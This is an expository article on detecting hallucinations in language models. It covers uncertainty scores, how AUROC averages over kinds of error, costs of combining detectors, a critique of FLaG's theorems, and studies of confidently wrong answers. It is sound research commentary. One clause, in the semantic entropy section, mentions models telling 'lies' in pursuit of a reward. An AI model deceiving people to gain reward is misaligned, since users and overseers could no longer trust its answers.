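# Why one uncertainty score misses many language-model hallucinations, and what combining signals achieves

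## Hallucinations, uncertainty scores and how detectors are graded

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. A hallucination is an answer that reads fluently and shows no sign of uncertainty but is false or unsupported. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define the term in nearly the same way, and their examples include a model that names Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*. They add that earlier and weaker language models often produced obvious nonsense. A current model's mistakes look much like its correct answers, so the two are hard to tell apart by wording alone.

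Researchers have therefore built detectors, many of which compute an uncertainty score, a number used to rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) lists more than thirty methods. A common complaint is that a single score misses some errors because models go wrong for different reasons. A model may lack the fact, have picked up a popular misconception, or make a reasoning mistake. A score that detects unstable errors, where the wrong answer changes each time someone asks the question, can miss entrenched errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer every time with high probability. How far the complaint holds depends on what goes into a score and how researchers grade it.

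### How a model writes an answer

The model first splits the question into tokens, word pieces of perhaps three or four characters. For every token the network computes a hidden state at each of its layers, a vector of several thousand numbers in most current models. Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, set out the last step compactly. A matrix $W_U$ turns the final layer's hidden state into one raw number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

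$$z_t = W_U h_t, \qquad p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(z_t)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer generated so far. The system picks the most likely token, or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, then adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less likely tokens. With random draws, the same question can produce a different answer each time.

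A detector can look for evidence of hallucination in the probabilities of the answer's tokens or in the hidden states that produce them. It can also run the question several times and compare the results, or prompt a model, either the same one or another, to judge whether the finished answer is right. Kang and colleagues group the methods roughly this way and note that some belong to more than one group.

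### Four kinds of score

The cheapest score is the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their natural logarithms are −0.11, −0.22 and −0.69, and the mean is −0.34. Values closer to zero mean more confidence, so a detector flips the sign to get an uncertainty score. Every extra token lowers the probability of the whole sequence, so dividing by the length $L$ keeps long answers from looking uncertain merely because they are long. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the same normalisation and concede that it has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

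Token probabilities have another awkward property. They mix doubt about the fact with doubt about the phrasing. A model that is sure of the capital of France may still spread its probability over "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to remove this effect. They sample several answers (ten in their main experiments) and group those that share a meaning. Two answers share a meaning when each entails the other in the context of the question, a check that the researchers gave to another language model. The score is the entropy over the groups,

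$$SE = -\sum_{c} P(c)\log P(c)$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of probability that falls on meaning $c$. When token probabilities are unavailable, a "discrete" version simply counts answers, and in their tests it did about as well.

One of their examples is the question of which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose the model gives G12C in three of five samples and G12D in the other two, all in different words. Grouping the answers by meaning gives shares of 0.6 and 0.4, so the discrete semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. It would be 0 if all five answers had the same meaning and ln 5, or about 1.61, if all five had different meanings. An entropy over exact wordings would also be about 1.61 here, because no two strings match.

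The 0.67 applies to the question as a whole, so all five answers get the same score, whether right or wrong. The method can also group answers incorrectly. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method treated these as two different meanings and raised a false alarm.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that vary with irrelevant factors such as the random seed. They excluded answers that are consistently wrong because of erroneous training data, "lies" that a model tells in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning, because they considered these to have different causes and need separate treatment. The method is weak on repeated errors, but these were outside its stated scope from the start. *What Hallucinations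 Have We Measured?* (2026) instead uses "semantic illusion" for inconsistency across samples and "confabulation" for a separate class of error, so the meaning of "confabulation" varies between papers.

A more direct approach is to ask the model whether its answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its proposed answer with two options, (A) True and (B) False. The score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to (A). For short answers, it worked better when the prompt also listed five sampled answers as "brainstormed ideas", so that the model could compare the proposed answer with alternatives. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to be near 50% whatever the answer. Adding examples mainly made the probabilities more accurate and did less to separate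 right answers from wrong ones.

The judge can also be a different model. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, had four judges rate each answer on a graded scale: the model that wrote it, the two other models in the study, and one from an outside provider. An independent judge may have learned facts that the first model did not. But models trained on similar text can share a misconception, in which case the judge rates the wrong answer highly.

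P(True) is classified inconsistently. Kang and colleagues treat it as self-checking because the model assesses its own answer, while Chauhan groups it with the token-probability scores because the number is a token probability. Either choice is defensible, but it affects how to read the results. In seven of Chauhan's twelve combinations of model and dataset, the best "token-probability" score is P(True), so those figures are weak evidence about the probabilities of the answer's own tokens.

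The remaining source of evidence is the hidden states. Kadavath and colleagues also trained a model to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer, from the question alone. That meant retraining the whole network. Farquhar and colleagues used a much simpler relative as a baseline: they left the network as it was and fitted a logistic regression to its final hidden state. A small classifier of this sort is a probe. In the notation of *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), a linear probe takes one hidden state $u$ and computes

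$$\hat{p}(\text{hallucination}) = \sigma(w^{\top}u)$$

where $w$ is a list of weights learned from answers that somebody has already marked right or wrong, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

Much of the skill lies in choosing $u$. *Prompt Embedding Probes* covers readings taken before the model writes anything and after it has processed the answer. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) takes the reading at the tokens that hold the exact answer, such as the name inside a longer sentence. *Grounding Probes* (2026) averages the hidden states of a second "observer" model over all the tokens of the response, so the detector needs no access to the model that wrote the text. It also gives a reason for keeping the probe linear, which is that a linear probe can only recover what the hidden states already encode in a simple form. A probe with several layers can compute the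 target itself, so it is unclear whether the information was in the model or in the probe.

These scores differ in what they demand of the user as well as in what they measure.

| Evidence | Example score | Answers to generate | Access to the model | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Mean log-probability | One | Token probabilities | None |
| Repeated samples | Semantic entropy | Several | Text is enough for the discrete version | None |
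| A model's judgement | P(True), or a judge's rating | One, or more if the prompt lists alternatives | Token probabilities for P(True), text for a rating | Optional, in the prompt |
| Hidden states | Linear probe | One | Internal vectors of the model or of an observer | Required |

### AUROC and thresholds

The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

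Suppose a model has answered five questions. The two wrong answers have uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and the three correct ones have 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each wrong answer with each correct one gives six pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three correct ones. The wrong answer at 0.3 scores higher than two of them but lower than the one at 0.4. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

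Farquhar and colleagues averaged results across 30 combinations of task and model, using models that are now several generations old. Semantic entropy reached 0.790, P(True) 0.698, the entropy over exact wordings 0.691 and the probe 0.687. Even the best of these put about one pair in five in the wrong order. The test counted every wrong answer as an error, including wrong answers the model gives repeatedly, which semantic entropy was never meant to catch. They therefore describe the result as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations.

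That mixing matters when judging single scores because AUROC averages over kinds of error. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers are unstable and the other half are entrenched. If a detector always gives the unstable errors higher uncertainty scores than correct answers, but scores the entrenched errors just like correct answers, its AUROC is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. A detector that is moderately good at both kinds of error can also get 0.75, so AUROC alone doesn't reveal that the first detector is useless against entrenched errors.

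AUROC also doesn't measure whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues trained their P(IK) classifier on trivia questions and tested it on arithmetic, where it ranked questions well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but gave poor probabilities. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.194, not much better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Training on a wider set of tasks that included arithmetic raised the AUROC only to 0.987 but cut the Brier score to 0.042.

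To use a ranking to decide which answers to flag, someone has to pick a threshold and flag every answer that scores above it. In the five-answer example, a threshold of 0.5 flags one of the two wrong answers and no correct ones. A threshold of 0.25 flags both wrong answers and one of the three correct ones. Chauhan chooses the threshold with the highest Youden's J, which is the share of wrong answers flagged minus the share of correct answers flagged. J is 0.5 for the higher threshold and 0.67 for the lower, so Chauhan's rule selects the lower. A hospital and a quiz app would presumably weigh a missed error against a false alarm differently. Kang and colleagues note that researchers generally prefer measures such as AUROC that need no threshold, since the right threshold depends on how each method scales its scores.

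All of these grades depend on labelling which answers are correct. Researchers do this by comparing the model's answer with a reference answer, either by matching words, which penalises correct paraphrases, or by asking a language model to decide. Results for a language model in this role are not interchangeable with results for one used as a detector, because a detector must judge the answer without the reference.

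### What "single score" means

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLaG* that hallucinations have varied causes, which makes it difficult for any "single global uncertainty score" to detect them reliably. Their own detector also returns one number for each answer, and it classes the answer as truthful when that number is zero or more. This is consistent with their argument because "single score" has more than one meaning.

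"One uncertainty score" can mean one output number, one input signal, or one rule for all answers. Nearly every detector produces a single output number, which is necessary for ranking answers or giving each a yes-or-no flag. The mean log-probability is an example of one input signal, since it uses only the probabilities of the answer's tokens. One rule for all answers is a formula that weighs the evidence in the same way whatever went wrong. The criticism of single scores applies to the single signal and the single rule. Alansari and Luqman make the milder form of this criticism when they conclude that one detection approach will struggle to do well in all circumstances and recommend combining complementary approaches.

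A detector that combines several signals can still apply a fixed rule. Medina and colleagues combine token-level uncertainty with a measure taken from the hidden states, but they use the same formula for every answer. Ye and colleagues also draw on both sources, but they let the weight of each piece of evidence depend on the answer. Their method is still one mathematical function, but it can count a low token probability heavily against one answer and hardly at all against another.

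The word "global" also has different meanings in these papers. Medina and colleagues use it for a signal that covers the whole response, the spread of its hidden states, in contrast to "local" uncertainty about individual tokens. They treat this global signal as part of the remedy. Ye and colleagues mostly use "global" for a scoring rule that treats all cases alike, which they object to, though they also call the last token's hidden state a "global representation".

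## What theory says about one score and several causes of error

The earlier example gave an AUROC of 0.75 for a detector that ranks unstable errors perfectly and entrenched ones at chance. This is one case of an identity that holds for every detector and any way of sorting wrong answers into types. It implies that a detector's AUROC can change while the detector stays the same.

### AUROC as an average over kinds of error

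In symbols, the AUROC is $P(u(W) > u(C))$, where $u$ is the uncertainty score, $W$ a random wrong answer and $C$ a random correct one, and a tie counts as half. Now sort the wrong answers into types, and let $w_k$ be the share of errors that belong to type $k$. Picking a wrong answer at random is the same as picking a type with probability $w_k$ and then picking an answer of that type. By the law of total probability,

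$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \sum_k w_k\,P\big(u(W)>u(C)\mid W \text{ is of type } k\big)=\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{AUROC}_k$$

where $\mathrm{AUROC}_k$ compares errors of type $k$ with all the correct answers.

If 80% of the errors are entrenched, the detector above has an AUROC of 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.60. More generally, a detector at chance on a share $e$ of the errors cannot score above $1 - e/2$, however good it is on the rest. The mix of errors can also change which of two detectors scores higher. A detector with an AUROC of 0.70 on both kinds of error scores lower than the specialised detector when the two kinds are equally common (0.70 against 0.75), but higher when 80% of errors are entrenched (0.70 against 0.60). Their scores are equal when 60% are entrenched. Two benchmarks can therefore rank the detectors differently just because one contains more popular misconceptions.

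Discrete semantic entropy may do worse than chance on entrenched errors, because it gives them all a score of zero. Suppose 70% of correct answers also score zero and the rest score higher. An entrenched error then ties with 70% of correct answers and scores below the other 30%, which gives an AUROC of 0.35 on that type. If 80% of errors are entrenched and the score ranks all other errors above every correct answer, the overall AUROC is 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

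### When the same value means opposite things

A detector that misses one kind of error needs a second signal that catches it. Adding signals may not be enough, though, if the meaning of a signal depends on the kind of question. Take two equally large groups of answers, each half right and half wrong, and a signal that is always 0 or 1:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 1 | 0 |
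| Correct answers | 0 | 1 |

Wrong answers always have a high value and correct answers a low one in group A, and the reverse is true in group B. Comparing a wrong answer with a correct one therefore scores 1 within group A, 0 within group B, and 0.5 in each of the two cross-group comparisons, where the values tie. These four comparisons are equally common, so the pooled AUROC is (1 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4, or 0.5. Anyone who knows which group each answer belongs to can flip the signal in group B and get an AUROC of 1.0.

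Giving the detector the group as a second signal does not help if the detector only adds the two with fixed weights. Write the score as $ax + bg$, where $x$ is the signal and $g$ is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. The wrong answers score $a$ and $b$, and the correct ones score $0$ and $a+b$. Both pairs have the same midpoint, so either they coincide or one pair lies inside the other. Whatever the values of $a$ and $b$, the wrong answers therefore score higher in exactly half of the comparisons with correct ones, counting ties as half. To do better, the signal's effect on the score has to depend on the group, for instance through a separate formula for each group.

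*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on clinical machine learning, gives the four-way calculation in general form, with each comparison weighted by how often it occurs. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) points out that the cross-group comparisons can also lower the overall figure when no signal reverses. If wrong answers score 0.4 and correct ones 0.2 in one group, but 0.9 and 0.7 in another, the ranking inside each group is perfect. Yet the pooled AUROC is 0.75 with equal groups, because the wrong answers at 0.4 fall below the correct ones at 0.7.

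Reversals do occur inside language models. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) reports a direction in hidden states that points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements partly follows this direction, so it fails on negated ones. The paper also reports a second direction that points from false to true for both kinds of statement. With this better signal, the detector did not need separate rules for affirmative and negated statements.

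Uncertainty scores show a milder version of the problem when questions allow different numbers of answers. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, built 539 sets of three related questions, in which one question has a single correct answer, one accepts any of several answers, and one lacks the context needed to answer it. If a question has $N$ equally good answers and a model divides its probability evenly among them, each answer has probability $1/N$ and a negative log-probability of $\log N$, which is 2.30 for ten answers. A model also scores 2.30 if it gives 10% probability to its answer to a question with one correct answer, but in that case the score is a sign of ignorance.

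Ambiguous questions caused the opposite error. The models almost never asked for clarification and instead confidently answered one reading, so their uncertainty was lower than on wrong answers to clear questions. Goloburda and colleagues counted these answers as wrong, including any that would be right under one reading, so their definition of error covers more than false answers.

They graded 16 scores on five models with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much accuracy improves when a system withholds its most uncertain answers. Random withholding gives 0 and a perfect ordering gives 1. On the clear questions, semantic density, which combines token probabilities with agreement between samples, reached 0.644, while the plain probability of the answer's tokens reached 0.580. With all three question types together, semantic density fell to 0.379 and the plain probability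 to 0.415. Combining the signals helped when they agreed, but the advantage disappeared once several valid answers or a hidden ambiguity made both signals misleading.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tests whether information about a question's ambiguity improves error prediction when several scores are already combined. The baseline is a small neural network that predicts errors from either one uncertainty score or six. The alternative uses two such networks, one for clear questions and one for ambiguous ones, and weights their outputs by the estimated probability that the question is ambiguous. Another version uses the dataset's ambiguity labels to choose between the two networks. The PRRs below are for one model, Qwen3-14B, on two sets of factual questions.

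| Questions | Scores used | Baseline | Estimated ambiguity | Labelled ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA | All six | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA | All six | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

Routing by ambiguity helped semantic entropy a lot and the full set of scores only a little. That seems reasonable, since a neural network with six scores can already learn to interpret one score in light of another. More surprisingly, estimated ambiguity often worked better than the ambiguity labels. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label. Alternatively, their ambiguity estimate may also carry information about whether the answer is correct, in which case some of the gain has nothing to do with ambiguity. They also chose the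 network settings on the same questions they used for these results, which may inflate all the figures.

### The price of flagging on either signal

The simplest way to combine two detectors is to flag an answer when either one flags it. Suppose each wrongly flags 5% of correct answers, independently of the other. The probability that neither flags a correct answer is 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025, so the combined false-alarm rate is 9.75%. With five such detectors, it is about 23%.

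The combined false-alarm rate depends on how often the detectors wrongly flag the same correct answers. If two detectors each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate stays at 5% when their false alarms always coincide and rises to 10%, the sum of the two rates, when they never do. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives this sum as the upper limit for medical tests, where combining results this way is called the "believe the positive" rule.

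Combining detectors can still be worthwhile despite the extra false alarms. Imagine 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct, 50 are unstable errors and 50 are entrenched errors. Each detector catches 80% of one kind of error and flags 5% of all other answers. One detector alone finds about 42 errors and raises 45 false alarms. If the detectors are independent, flagging every answer that either one flags finds 81 errors and raises about 88 false alarms. Flagging only the answers that both flag would cut the false alarms to about two but find only four errors, so it makes little sense for detectors that catch different errors.

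To keep the combined false-alarm rate at 5%, each of the two detectors would need a stricter threshold, with a false-alarm rate of about 2.5%, and would then miss more errors. Statisticians call the build-up of false alarms across several tests the multiple-testing problem, and *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) treats the use of several hallucination scores as a case of it.

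### The best test when errors have several causes

A detector can combine signals without first turning each one into an alarm. If we knew how often each pattern of evidence occurs among correct answers and among wrong ones, the best score would be the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence given a correct answer divided by its probability given a wrong one. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) proves, implies that no other test catches more errors at the same false-alarm rate than a test based on this ratio. The ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC, a result that *Feature Cross Search via Submodular Optimization* (2021) calls folklore.

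Ye and colleagues work out what this ratio looks like when answers come from several groups, as part of the case for FLaG, their trained detector that sorts answers into groups. They write $y=1$ for a truthful answer and $y=0$ for a hallucination, so a high score means the opposite of a high uncertainty score. Their model assumes that the evidence $x$ comes from a mixture of $K$ groups:

$$p(x \mid y) = \sum_{g=1}^{K} \pi_y(g)\,p_g(x \mid y)$$

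Here $\pi_1(g)$ is the share of truthful answers that belong to group $g$, and $\pi_0(g)$ is its share of hallucinations. The function $p_g(x \mid y)$ describes how often each pattern of evidence occurs in that group. The log-likelihood ratio within a group is

$$\ell_g(x) = \log\frac{p_g(x \mid y=1)}{p_g(x \mid y=0)}$$

Theorem 4.1 expresses the overall log-likelihood ratio, $\Lambda^\star(x)$, in terms of these group ratios. The derivation starts by putting the mixture into the top and bottom of the overall ratio:

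$$\frac{p(x\mid 1)}{p(x\mid 0)} = \frac{\sum_g \pi_1(g)\,p_g(x\mid 1)}{\sum_{g'} \pi_0(g')\,p_{g'}(x\mid 0)}$$

Each term in the numerator can then be multiplied and divided by $\pi_0(g)\,p_g(x\mid 0)$:

$$\pi_1(g)\,p_g(x\mid 1) = \pi_0(g)\,p_g(x\mid 0)\cdot\frac{\pi_1(g)}{\pi_0(g)}\cdot e^{\ell_g(x)}$$

The first factor, divided by the denominator of the overall ratio, is the probability that the answer belongs to group $g$ if it is a hallucination. This follows from Bayes' rule:

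$$p(g\mid x,y=0)=\frac{\pi_0(g)\,p_g(x\mid 0)}{\sum_{g'}\pi_0(g')\,p_{g'}(x\mid 0)}$$

Substituting it and taking the logarithm gives the theorem:

$$\Lambda^\star(x)=\log\sum_{g=1}^{K}p(g\mid x,y=0)\,\exp\!\left(\ell_g(x)+\log\frac{\pi_1(g)}{\pi_0(g)}\right)$$

This is the log-marginal form. The test scores the evidence separately under each group, exponentiates the scores, averages them, weighting each group by its plausibility, and takes the logarithm of the result. The term $\log(\pi_1(g)/\pi_0(g))$ adjusts for groups that contain more truthful answers or more hallucinations than others.

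That adjustment can matter most. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also ran tests on NCQA, a set of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence. Both "yes" and "no" count as correct on the ambiguous questions, so Qwen3-14B got all of those right, compared with 56% of the clear ones. Adding the ambiguity labels to all six scores raised the PRR from 0.499 to 0.967. Most of that increase presumably came from knowing which questions the model could not get wrong. The result is also fragile because there were only 100 test questions.

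A softer version of the reversal example shows how the formula behaves. Suppose the signal is 1 for 90% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones in group A, and the other way round in group B. The groups are equally common among correct and wrong answers, so the adjustment is zero. For an answer with a signal of 1, the likelihood ratio is 1/9 in group A and 9 in group B. If the answer is wrong, it has a 90% chance of coming from group A. The formula therefore gives

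$$\Lambda^\star=\log\left(0.9\times\tfrac{1}{9}+0.1\times 9\right)=\log 1=0$$

The signal carries no information about correctness, and the result of the best test reflects this. Averaging the two log ratios with the same weights would instead give −1.76, which could be mistaken for fairly strong evidence of error.

A second signal might identify the group correctly 90% of the time but carry no information about correctness by itself. If this signal points to group A, $\Lambda^\star$ becomes −1.52. If it identified group A with certainty, $\Lambda^\star$ would be −2.20. The entire gain comes from learning the group, so the log-marginal formula cannot help when the evidence doesn't reveal an answer's group. It also cannot help with an entrenched error that looks exactly like a correct answer in every signal, because the ratio is then 1 in every group.

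### What the theorem leaves open

Ye and colleagues write that the optimal statistic "necessarily" takes the log-marginal form. The algebra is correct, but it holds for any division of the answers into groups, provided that no group contains evidence that is possible for correct answers and impossible for wrong ones. The groups could be mechanisms, such as missing facts and learned misconceptions, or questions with an odd or even number of letters. *Uniform Consistency in Nonparametric Mixture Models* (2021) notes that any probability distribution can be written as a mixture in infinitely many ways, since one can split it along any event. The theorem is therefore not evidence that hallucinations have distinct mechanisms, or that a detector's learned groups match them.

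The form is not unique either. An appendix to the paper on FLaG points out that one can factor the numerator instead of the denominator, and the weights then become the group probabilities for a truthful answer. Carrying that through gives

$$\Lambda^\star(x)=-\log\sum_{g=1}^{K}p(g\mid x,y=1)\,\exp\!\left(-\ell_g(x)-\log\frac{\pi_1(g)}{\pi_0(g)}\right)$$

which is the same number. With one group, either formula reduces to the ordinary log-likelihood ratio. A detector can also skip groups altogether and estimate the probability that an answer is correct given the evidence. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) shows that this probability maximises the AUROC as well, because it always rises with the likelihood ratio. A sufficiently flexible classifier with enough data would learn the same ranking. Groups may make that ranking easier to learn from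 a limited number of labelled answers, but that is an empirical matter.

The optimal statistic is also a single number, so Theorem 4.1 gives no reason to object to a single output. It supports only the claim that the best rule may need to treat the same evidence differently in different circumstances.

Which rule is best also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose group A in the original reversal example makes up 80% of both correct and wrong answers. Treating a high signal as a sign of error then gives an AUROC of 0.80, and this is the best rule available without group information. If group B later makes up 80%, the same rule gives 0.20. The theorem does not guarantee that a detector will still work after such a change, and Ye and colleagues leave stronger shifts in the data to future work.

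### Whether more groups bring the detector closer to the best test

FLaG does not know the true group distributions, so it learns weights and group scores in their place. Theorem 4.2 is meant to show that the substitute improves as the number of groups grows. For some setting of FLaG's parameters, it states, the largest gap between FLaG's score $s(x)$ and the optimal statistic satisfies

$$\sup_x\left|s(x)-\Lambda^\star(x)\right|=O\!\left(K^{-1/d}\right)$$

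where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the evidence vector that FLaG builds for each answer.

The proof covers the space of evidence vectors with $K$ balls and gives every answer near the centre of a ball the value of $\Lambda^\star$ at that centre as its score. It assumes that $\Lambda^\star$ is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes no faster than some fixed rate as the evidence vector changes. The error is then at most that rate times the radius of the balls. Using more balls allows a smaller radius, which in $d$ dimensions shrinks in proportion to $K^{-1/d}$.

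In two dimensions, going from 1 group to 64 would cut the bound to an eighth. FLaG's evidence vector is much larger. Ye and colleagues set its dimension equal to the hidden size of the language model, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists that as 4,096 for the 8-billion-parameter model, one of the two they used for their main results. The bound with 64 groups, relative to the bound with one, is

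$$64^{-1/4096}\approx 0.99899$$

Increasing the number of groups from 1 to 64, the default in FLaG, therefore shrinks the bound by about 0.1%. Halving the bound would take $2^{4096}$ groups.

The groups may still be useful, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, and the actual error could fall much faster. Evidence vectors from real answers may also lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions. If that surface had ten dimensions, 64 groups would cut the bound by about a third, but Ye and colleagues do not estimate its dimension. The theorem also shows only that good parameters exist, not that training will find them. It assumes that the evidence vector retains everything relevant to $\Lambda^\star$. If two answers have the same vector but different true likelihood ratios, no number of groups will separate them.

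The proof has another difficulty, which the short statement of the theorem omits. The construction with balls assigns each answer to exactly one group, while FLaG spreads it over all of them. The appendix accounts for this with an extra term:

$$\sup_x\left|s(x)-\Lambda^\star(x)\right|\le L\,C\,K^{-1/d}+\sup_x\,(K-1)\,e^{B}\,e^{-\Delta(x)/\tau}$$

In the first part, $L$ is the Lipschitz rate and $C$ depends on the shape of the evidence space. In the second, $B$ limits how far the groups' scores can differ, and $\tau$ is a temperature that controls how sharply FLaG favours the closest group. The affinity gap $\Delta(x)$ is an answer's cosine similarity to its closest group minus its cosine similarity to the second-closest group.

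A small gap makes the second part large. With 64 groups and Ye and colleagues' temperature of 0.1, the gap must be about 0.87 to reduce this part to 0.01, even with $e^B$ at its minimum of 1. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, the runner-up's similarity would have to be 0.13 or less. For an answer midway between two groups, the gap is zero and the second part is at least 63 at any temperature. With only one group, the second part is zero, so the full bound can be larger with 64 groups than with one.

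A more careful proof could probably control this term, because groups that tie for closest should have similar values of $\Lambda^\star$. The proof in the appendix omits this argument, so it establishes the $K^{-1/d}$ rate only if every answer is well away from the boundaries between groups, or if the second part is otherwise negligible.

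## Experiments that separate kinds of wrong answer

Researchers can split an overall AUROC into one figure per type of error however they divide the errors, but the split is informative only if they define the types by something other than the score under test. If a researcher calls every wrong answer with a semantic entropy of zero "entrenched" and then reports that semantic entropy misses entrenched errors, the result is true by definition. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 avoid this circularity, at least in part, by checking how a model answers the same question when the prompt changes.

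### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answers that a model gives with high certainty even though it can answer the question correctly. They call these CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". A model can also be certain and wrong because it learned a misconception, in which case it may never have learned the right answer. They left such errors to later work, so their figures do not describe wrong answers in general.

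The researchers tested whether a model knew an answer by asking the question after three worked examples and collecting six answers. One was generated greedily, always taking the most likely token, and the other five were sampled randomly at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the model as knowing the answer if all six matched the reference exactly. The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two standard sets of factual questions. The models were base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus a Gemma model with 27 billion.

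They then asked the model the known questions again, each time after one of two new introductions. In the first, a child asks for help with a school project. The second, which contains deliberate misspellings, describes two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a hard test and gain nothing by leaving a blank. They counted a greedy answer as a hallucination if it no longer contained the reference answer, unless simple checks suggested a synonym or a variant spelling. Those checks removed between 10% and 45% of the candidate hallucinations.

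Most of the known answers were still right after the change. With the child's introduction, the base Mistral model gave 18,916 right answers and 691 wrong ones on TriviaQA.

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy over ten samples. For each measure, they chose the threshold between "certain" and "uncertain" that gave the fewest errors when certain answers were counted as right and uncertain ones as wrong.

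They used equal numbers of wrong and correct answers, which makes this rule equivalent to choosing the threshold with the highest Youden's J. With the natural proportions, correct answers would have dominated the sum and lowered the threshold, making more of the errors look certain.

Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still exceeded the threshold, depending on the model, the introduction and the measure. For base Mistral on TriviaQA with the child's introduction, the threshold was a first-token probability of 0.5, and about 20% of the errors were above it. That is roughly 140 of the 19,600 questions the model knew, or 0.7%. The problem looked worse after instruction tuning, when about 20% of Mistral's errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. The larger Gemma model was about as certain of its errors as the smaller one, and sometimes slightly more so.

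Any imperfect score leaves some errors on the wrong side of its threshold, so these figures could be ordinary miss rates. Simhi and colleagues tested this by comparing the confident errors under the two introductions using Jaccard similarity, the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model on TriviaQA, with confidence measured by first-token probability, the overlap was 36%, compared with 8% for random sets of errors of the same size.

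An appendix makes a more informative comparison, with the *least* confident errors. In the tuned Mistral model, these overlapped by 14%, so the confident errors were more repeatable. In the base model, the overlap was 28% for the most confident errors and 23% for the least confident, against 5% for random sets. Most of the base model's overlap therefore seems to arise because a question that yields high or low certainty after one introduction tends to do the same after the other, which would happen without any special kind of error.

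The labels are also noisy. The paper prints six examples of confident errors, one per model, and two of the "wrong" answers look right. One question asks for the measure of the number of different species in an area. The reference answer is "biodiversity", but the Gemma model's answer, "species richness", is the standard term. Another question asks who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The tuned Gemma model named Molly Parker, who played her in the 2018 series, while the reference answer is June Lockhart, from the 1960s original. Cases like these inflate the count of confident errors, because high confidence is reasonable when an answer is correct. The "species richness" answer also counted as high-certainty even though its first-token probability was only 0.31.

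### Knowledge and certainty as separate axes

Later in 2025, some of the same researchers built a fuller classification on the same method. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts wrong answers by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and whether it is certain.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model does not know it | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

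Certainty here comes from the same three measures as before. An answer in the "informed hedging" cell may contain no visible hedge.

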